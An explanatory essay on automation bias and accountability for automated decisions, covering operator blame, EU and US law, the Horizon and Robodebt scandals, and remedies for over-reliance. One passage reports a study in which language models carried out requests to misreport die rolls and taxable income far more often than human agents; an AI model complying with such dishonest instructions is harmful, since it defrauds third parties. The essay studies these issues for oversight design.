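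Even an attentive driver might have failed, though. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. The driver can deserve some blame and still receive too much, and punishing her would not have fixed Uber's lack of a safety plan. By November 2019, investigators had made Uber's failings public too, which is consistent with Elish's view that the operator is most exposed to blame soon after an accident.

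On Kiener's account, the engineers, the managers and the driver all owe Herzberg's family an explanation. This seems right, but the driver's case is harder than it appears because her main contribution was an omission. Kiener discusses two theories of causation. On one, causing something means transferring energy to it, and on the other, it means making a difference to whether it happens. A driver who fails to brake transfers no energy, so Kiener's account covers her omission only on the second theory.

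### Blame and the motive to defer

The prospect of blame can also affect decisions before anything goes wrong. Suppose a doctor receives yes-or-no advice from a machine and thinks there is a probability *p* that it is wrong. Let *F* be the blame the doctor expects for following wrong advice, and *R* the blame for rejecting right advice. The expected blame is *pF* for following the advice and (1 − *p*)*R* for rejecting it, so following it is safer for the doctor whenever:

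*p* < *R* / (*R* + *F*)

If a doctor would be blamed equally for following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, the doctor can minimize blame by following advice that is more likely right than wrong, which is also best for accuracy. If rejecting right advice brings three times as much blame, the doctor has a reason to follow advice unless it is more than 75% likely to be wrong. That includes advice the doctor is 70% sure is wrong. If such estimates are sound, following this advice gives 70 of every 100 patients the wrong answer, compared with 30 if the doctor rejects it. If following wrong advice brings three times as much blame instead, the doctor has a reason to reject advice that is up to 75% likely to be right.

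Operators can face more blame for overriding a machine than for failing to intervene, or the reverse. At Three Mile Island, people blamed the operators for overriding an automatic safety system, and a local journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if they had left the pumps alone. In Tempe, people blamed the driver for not intervening. An operator who expects equal blame for both mistakes has no motive to defer to the machine, but will be blamed for its errors as well as their own.

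Authoritative framing probably makes it riskier to reject a system's advice than to follow it. An aviation expert said in 1986 that Airbus's new A320 would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". A pilot who wrongly overrules such a system looks reckless, while one who follows it has an excuse. Workplaces can add to this pressure. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for officials to rely on automation. They remain responsible on paper but have little to gain from questioning it. This fits the pattern among Skitka's students, who made more errors the more they felt the aid let them off-load responsibility.

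### Delegation and dishonesty

People can also delegate to a machine something they want done but would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people privately saw ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six always paid best. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Honesty rates were nearly the same in both experiments.

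| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Telling the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Someone who turns a dial towards profit states only a goal, without having to spell out a lie such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". The dial's intermediate settings may exaggerate the difference, since a person could choose one without a clear plan to cheat. But the main findings held when the analysis used the size of the reported rolls instead.

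Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating morally easier, because people can profit without telling the machine exactly how to cheat. The pattern of cheating supports this, but participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear trend. There was also no real responsibility gap, because people could foresee the result even when they avoided spelling it out. The researchers asked a separate group to predict what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, and the most common predictions were accurate.

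When 390 people instead wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no significant difference between instructions for humans and those for machines. In a second task, people instructed an agent to report their earnings, which were subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

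The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. An explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty. Such a ban has to name the particular form of cheating in advance, whereas many human agents refused without one.

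## Who answers in law for an automated decision

When a bank refuses a loan because of a low credit score, the applicant may struggle to find anyone who will explain or defend the decision. The company that calculated the score can say that the bank decided, and the bank may not know how the company arrived at the score. Much of the law on automated decisions deals with this problem. It must also settle what a human reviewer must be able to do and who must prove that the computer was wrong.

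### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

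The word "solely" seems to offer companies an easy way to avoid the rule by having a person take the last step. The German credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument after a lender turned down a woman identified in court papers as OQ. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

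In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because the credit agency, SCHUFA, would not have made the decision and the bank would not have the information. Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies. The judges left it to the German court to determine whether German law provided one.

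This test depends on how people use a score, not on what its maker calls it. But heavy reliance on a score is hard to prove. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the judges relied on the German court's description of what banks do. A high refusal rate alone would be weak evidence, just as agreement between a person and an aid is weak evidence of reliance. If a bank refuses 96 of 100 applicants with low scores, but its staff would have refused 90 of them without seeing the scores, the scores changed few decisions. The test also makes the lawfulness of a score depend on how each bank uses it. The same score could be a decision when one bank follows it automatically and only information when another treats it as one factor among many, and the agency may not know how each bank uses it.

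A company also cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims from drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that the staff had played more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice added to the right to an explanation in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The judges ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the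 company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. An explanation can help someone find a mistake in their own file, such as somebody else's debt, but it is less useful for finding bias against a group.

### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

When a person really makes the decision, Article 22 no longer protects the applicant, and the quality of that person's review matters more. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for this review in "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to The National Law Review.

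Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on the output. The article calls this tendency automation bias, though statutes rarely name psychological biases.

The article mainly obliges the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to supply it in a form that makes this oversight possible. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article makes the individual reviewer liable for accepting bad advice. If a bank clerk approves every recommendation, a regulator would ask whether the software gave the clerk a fair chance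 to notice errors and whether the bank chose a suitable clerk and supported them.

A duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. An inspector cannot observe awareness, a wrong decision does not prove that the reviewer was biased, and a provider could claim to have met the requirement with a paragraph in the manual. Awareness may also do little good. Skitka's students knew that their aid would sometimes be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch would be measurable, but the AI Act does not set one.

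The other requirements are easier to inspect. A regulator can check whether reviewers have the authority to overrule the system, how many cases they handle in an hour and whether the screen shows them anything except the recommendation. Naming automation bias in the law may also affect lawsuits indirectly, because a provider can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen a problem described in the law that governs its product.

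For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The rule might not have helped Angela Lipps, who was jailed in North Dakota after a false match, even if it had applied. A second officer would have compared the same two faces, and Article 14 does not require reviewers to look for other evidence, such as the bank records that cleared her.

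None of these oversight rules applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products, Leaseurope reports. If a recruiting program rejects an applicant in Europe today, the applicant can therefore rely on the GDPR but not on Article 14.

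### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid liability by blaming its website's chatbot in a dispute over a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares (discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family) in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but did not get the discount.

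In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

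The airline had also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. The tribunal still found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable, though a psychologist might see it as a mild case of automation bias. Customers had no reason to think that one part of the website was more trustworthy than another, and Air Canada did not explain why they should have to check one against the other. The tribunal put the duty to check on the company that published the answer, which could correct it once for every customer.

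*Moffatt* is a narrow precedent, however. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and cited contract terms without producing them. A company that prominently warned customers to confirm a chatbot's answers could argue that relying on them was unreasonable. That argument probably should not succeed if the company also advertises the chatbot as the quickest way to get an answer.

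### The job applicant and the software vendor

Air Canada was blaming its own website, but employers usually buy their recruiting software, so a rejected applicant has to work out whether to sue the employer, the vendor or both. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the vendor Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

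Workday replied that it only supplied software. US discrimination laws apply to employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, to its tools. Under her ruling, it makes no difference whether software or a person carries out the function.

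Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire and only applies the employer's rule. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some applicants and rejected others.

Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers did not know about the screening. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about it to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. This responsibility gap is more ordinary than the one Matthias described, because somebody is plainly to blame and the gap exists only if the law defines "employer" too narrowly.

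The ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts that showed intent. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it.

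Workday's marketing has made its defence harder. Its website offered to save employers time "by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". When Mobley asked to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim, Workday objected that it did not recommend applicants or screen them out. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin contrasted this with the website's advertisement of "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" and Workday's own description of a tool that grades applicants' skills from "strong" to "low". She wrote that the software could take part in the decision even if it could not reject anyone without an employer's involvement. A vendor that markets its product as a decision-maker may therefore find it hard to persuade a judge that the product is only a decision aid.

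The company still says its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and customers "maintain full control", as a spokesperson told ITPro for *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Both claims could be formally true even if the tools greatly influence hiring. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants had full control, but their choices closely followed the AI's recommendations.

In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, even though many of the plaintiffs live and applied for jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening tools from its California headquarters, according to the law firm Duane Morris's podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Federal agencies are less likely to help them now. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley at an earlier stage. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered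 the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order does not prevent private lawsuits.

The plaintiffs now want to represent potentially millions of applicants in class actions. According to Duane Morris, they report in their motion that rejection rates differed from the expected level by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. Differences that large are almost certainly not due to chance, but these figures do not measure how large the disadvantage is. If software rejected 80% of a million people in one group and 81% of a million in another, the gap would be about 18 standard deviations but would change the outcome for only one applicant in a hundred. A difference between groups also does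 not show that the software caused it.

Workday attacked the evidence of causation in two filings on November 10, 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. The company asked Lin to refuse the class actions and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It argued that:

- two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them;
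- there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000 people at all;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation;
- the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last point, that people did equally badly where the features were off, is weak evidence that the features made little difference. It would be strong evidence if it came from a random sample of applicants, but it comes from declarations by people who joined the lawsuit because almost every employer had rejected them. Someone rejected almost 100% of the time where the AI is off cannot do noticeably worse where it is on. A better test would use all applicants and check whether the gap between older and younger ones is wider at employers that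 use the features, but that requires the missing data on age.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members could still bring their own cases, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). That may not help them much, because few people could afford the statistical analysis needed to prove disparate impact.

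### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

An applicant who sees only a rejection email cannot tell whether software scored the application, so the outcome of a case like Mobley's can depend on which side has to prove what. In the UK Post Office scandal, courts took a computer system's reliability for granted and wrongly convicted people on its evidence.

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of those branches, found shortfalls in their accounts that they could not explain. The Post Office demanded that they make up the difference and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. In England and Wales it could bring these cases itself, so the organisation claiming the loss also investigated it and decided whether to prosecute. Seema Misra, who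 ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer records in an English criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended doing so. The commission thought most computer errors were either easy to notice or caused by incorrect data entry. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

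In theory, the presumption does little to weaken a defendant's case. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the presumption no longer applies once there is real evidence of a fault. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that contained the evidence of Horizon's faults. Subpostmasters saw only that the cash in their drawers did not match the figure on the screen.

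The presumption also invites the statistical mistake of judging whether a shortfall is real by how rarely the system fails overall, rather than by how often the shortfalls it reports are false. In an invented example, a system serves 10,000 branches. In one year it creates a false shortfall in 50 of them, and subpostmasters steal money in another 50. The system has worked properly in 99.5% of branches, which sounds reliable enough to convict on. But prosecutors look only at the 100 branches with shortfalls, and in half of those the subpostmaster is innocent.

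Subpostmasters eventually sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop the subpostmasters from proving that the system was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The magazine had first reported their complaints in 2009.

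In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had effectively tried to reverse the burden of proof, by treating a shortfall in an unreliable system as a definite loss and leaving the accused to show that no money was missing. The presumption was only part of the problem, because the Post Office had also failed in its duty as a prosecutor to disclose evidence that might help the defence.

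Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The act did not cover the roughly 100 subpostmasters whom the government's benefits department had prosecuted with the Post Office's support. Reviews of those cases were still delayed in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The act also left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change it.

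Making whoever relies on a system disclose its known faults and error logs would be more useful than bringing back section 69. Section 69 would require proof that the computer was working properly for every till receipt and breath test, and the Post Office was so sure of Horizon that it would readily have certified that it was working. The duty to disclose should fall on the party relying on the system because the accused cannot get those records. The tribunal in *Moffatt* applied a similar principle to a smaller question. Air Canada was best placed to show what the bereavement fare would have been but offered no evidence, so the tribunal accepted the customer's figure.

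### Robodebt and the burden of disproof

In Australia, an administrative procedure moved the burden to the individual, without any rule about computer evidence. From 2015 to 2019, the government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software compared the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, which the tax records did not show, so the software often divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

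An invented example shows why this failed. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, but she earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full amount. Averaging treats her A$26,000 as earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. Those earnings would have reduced her benefit by A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, so she appears to owe A$6,500, even though she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging was reliable only for people whose income was steady throughout the year.

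Before Robodebt, officials generally checked such discrepancies with employers before raising a debt. Under the scheme, the person had to explain the discrepancy, often by finding payslips several years old. Anyone who did not reply, or no longer had the payslips, could end up with a debt based on the average, so people who struggled with paperwork were more likely to have to pay.

In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated in this way. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people.

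Unlike Horizon, which had bugs, Robodebt's software did the calculations officials had designed it to do, so proof that it was working properly would not have helped anyone decide whether a debt was real. The government would have had to show that averaging income was a sound way to work out what a particular person had earned in a particular fortnight, and it could not.

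## What reduces automation bias

Laws that require human oversight protect people only if the overseers catch a useful share of the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tried to raise that share by training people, warning them, and changing when they see the advice and what comes with it. Judging any of these remedies requires knowing how it affects both the wrong advice that people follow and the right advice that they reject, because getting people to ignore the machine entirely would end over-reliance but also lose the benefit of its correct advice.

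### Instructions and a second person

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check the system's output. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with the flight simulator, in which 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group also had to check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

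Neither the order to check nor the "Verify" prompt reduced errors. Teaching students about the bias reduced commission errors. Those who had this lesson followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. The lesson did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check at a particular moment, whereas catching an unannounced event means watching the gauges all the time. Skitka counted only the two kinds of error, so the results don't show whether the trained students also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions.

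Having a partner made no difference to either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so pairs should have missed about 0.6 events. But the partner also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as they did alone. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a busy colleague to notice problems. It is much weaker evidence about two people who each judge the case separately, as the EU's AI Act will require for some face matches.

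### General warnings

A warning takes almost no effort to add. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings using their invented disease. The AI was wrong about the same type of image every time. The table shows how often people misclassified those images, first with the AI's advice and then without it.

| Experiment | What people heard | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards |
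|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | The same warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that it is better to state an AI's error rate than its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. The general warning cut errors by about 13 points in the second experiment, but the same words cut them by only 3 points in the third, a reduction that could easily be due to chance. Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors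 as those who worked without the AI.

The warnings did not seem to make people reject correct advice. In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on the images that the AI classified correctly. But participants could easily classify most of these images themselves, so they had little need for the advice. A warning might do more harm to someone who can't tell whether the AI is right.

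People can know roughly how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its answers to doubt. Of the three groups, the people who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy later gave the closest estimate of its error rate (22%, against a true rate of 17%), but they still copied the most errors.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both over-reliance and under-reliance. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, the reminder improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = .04), but the p-value was not adjusted for the study's many comparisons. The reminder did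 not improve the balance for the jars or make final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

Other participants saw red or pink highlighting on the words that GPT-4o had been least certain of. These participants followed wrong advice less often on the logic questions, but were also less likely to fully adopt good estimates for the jars. Bo and colleagues note that a fixed reminder may lose its effect as people get used to it. Each participant saw the reminder only four times.

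### Warnings about a particular answer

A warning is more useful if it appears mainly with wrong answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial with AI-trained doctors. They asked 72 doctors to diagnose six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, along with a percentage rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

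The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. The plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red for an average below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green for an average of 100%, and orange in between.

Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference when the recommendation was correct, the gain on cases with flawed recommendations would be about 15 points. But the published result combines both types of case, so the signals could have helped more than that on the flawed recommendations while making doctors doubt some correct ones. The trial also cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced the gain.

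The doctors may have thought harder when they saw a red light, or they may simply have obeyed it. Obeying an accurate light would still improve their scores, but the doctors would add little, since the hospital could program the software to withhold any recommendation that gets a red light. To find out which happened, researchers could show some doctors misleading lights. Doctors who were using their own judgment would still catch some errors under a green light and accept some correct advice under a red one.

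Obeying the lights would also be risky outside the trial, where wrong recommendations are probably less common. Suppose the light is red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 100 recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 40 of the 45 red lights are correct. If only 10 are wrong, 8 of the 17 red lights are correct, so a doctor who rejected everything marked red would reject more right advice than wrong. A real model's mistakes may also be harder for other models to detect than planted ones, especially when one of the raters is the model that made them. A green light on such a mistake could do the same harm as mammography software that leaves a cancer unmarked.

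### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, makes people think about the problem before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right about 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

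When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the three forcing conditions followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw its suggestion immediately. They also found the right ingredient more often (27% compared with 8%), though people without any AI found it 49% of the time. For the whole decision, including the substitute, forcing lowered over-reliance only from 30% to 26%, and this difference was not statistically significant.

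Forcing made little difference to accuracy across all the meals. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that it lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 79% of the time. The estimate is rough, but it shows why forcing can be a bad choice when the AI is usually right.

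People rated the forcing versions as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the versions they liked and trusted least. With the forcing versions, people who enjoy demanding thinking made significantly better full decisions when the AI was wrong, while the improvement for others could have been chance. Still, both groups got better at finding the ingredient.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog*, a 2026 paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Bo and colleagues left out GPT-4o's final answer, so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. People followed wrong advice less often, but they took significantly longer, and on the jar task they also used good advice less.

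*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed advice on a task like the one in the Lipps case. People judged whether two photos showed the same man, with help from software that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people could choose whether to see the software's answer. They asked for it in 27% of cases and overall did no better than when they saw every answer automatically.

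In another experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the software's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table shows their mistakes as a share of all decisions.

| Type of mistake | Answer shown immediately | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, software right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Both wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| All mistakes | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The difference in total mistakes was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. These figures show the reverse. Their measure of over-reliance leaves out cases in which a person independently made the same mistake as the software. Those people saw no disagreement, so they had no reason to look again.

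The published figures imply that when people disagreed with the software, they switched to its answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. Switching raised their accuracy from about 88% on their first answers to 93%, slightly above the software's. Deciding before seeing the software's answer can therefore preserve a person's independent judgment, but it doesn't help when both make the same mistake.

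### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation helps people catch errors if checking it is easier than doing the task. If a program gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, a person can confirm this with one multiplication, which is much faster than finding the factors by hand. If a program gives "leadership" as its reason for recommending a job applicant, a recruiter still has to read the whole application to check the recommendation.

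*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes people as weighing the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, so they may also engage more when they have more to gain from being right.

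This may also be why people accepted more wrong answers from Theta, the invented model, when it gave explanations and fewer when it linked to sources. People can use a source to confirm a fact that an explanation only asserts. Microsoft (2024), a review of about 50 papers, likewise reports that explanations designed for verification, an AI's critiques of its own answers, and first-person hedges help reduce over-reliance.

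Designers can make an AI's work easier to check by dividing it into steps. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were better able to verify and correct an AI's data analysis when it came as a series of steps and assumptions they could edit. Many explanations don't make checking easier, which may be why a meta-analysis cited by Vicente and Matute found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

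### Accountability and feedback

Skitka's students who off-loaded responsibility made more errors, which suggests that reviewers should have to answer for their decisions. But if a manager asks for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the system, the reviewer has an incentive to defer to it. Asking about a random sample of both acceptances and overrides would remove that incentive.

Rewards seem to work better when people also learn how they are doing. Shaw and Nave tested payment combined with immediate feedback, one of the few remedies that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In Beck's experiment, a bonus alone made no consistent difference. But feedback is hard to provide in many jobs. For example, a recruiter rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

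### Planted errors, workload and override rates

An organisation can create its own feedback by planting errors. It adds cases with known wrong advice to a reviewer's queue, records which ones the reviewer catches, and corrects the rest before they affect anyone. The closest laboratory test is the life-support experiment, in which an early failure made people less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. Early errors did not have this effect in Beck's experiment, where some people may not have noticed them. Organisations should therefore tell reviewers which planted errors they missed.

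Employers can also use planted errors to measure how well a reviewer performs, but a few are not enough. If a reviewer catches 7 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. With 70 out of 100, it narrows to between 60% and 79%. The errors should resemble real ones, since people who catch swapped digits may still miss errors that take knowledge of the rules to spot, as Beck's participants did. An employer could also plant the same error in cases about different groups to see whether reviewers correct it more often for one of them. To detect under-reliance, the employer would have to include cases where the advice is known to be right.

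The effect of workload seems to depend on the job. Competing tasks made people miss the automation's failures in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, but interruptions and harder tasks did not increase errors in the prescribing experiment. Reducing other duties is therefore most likely to help people who watch a live process and cannot go back to what they missed. Neither experiment tested a limit on how many cases a reviewer handles in a day, which is the measure an employer could most easily adopt.

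Override rates are easy to collect, but using them to reduce automation bias has less experimental support than planting errors or lightening workloads. A low rate can show that review is failing. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer overrides it in 1%, the reviewer is catching at most a tenth of its errors. A higher rate does not show that review is working, because the reviewer may be overriding correct answers. Setting a target would make the rate even less informative, since a reviewer could meet it by rejecting cases at random.
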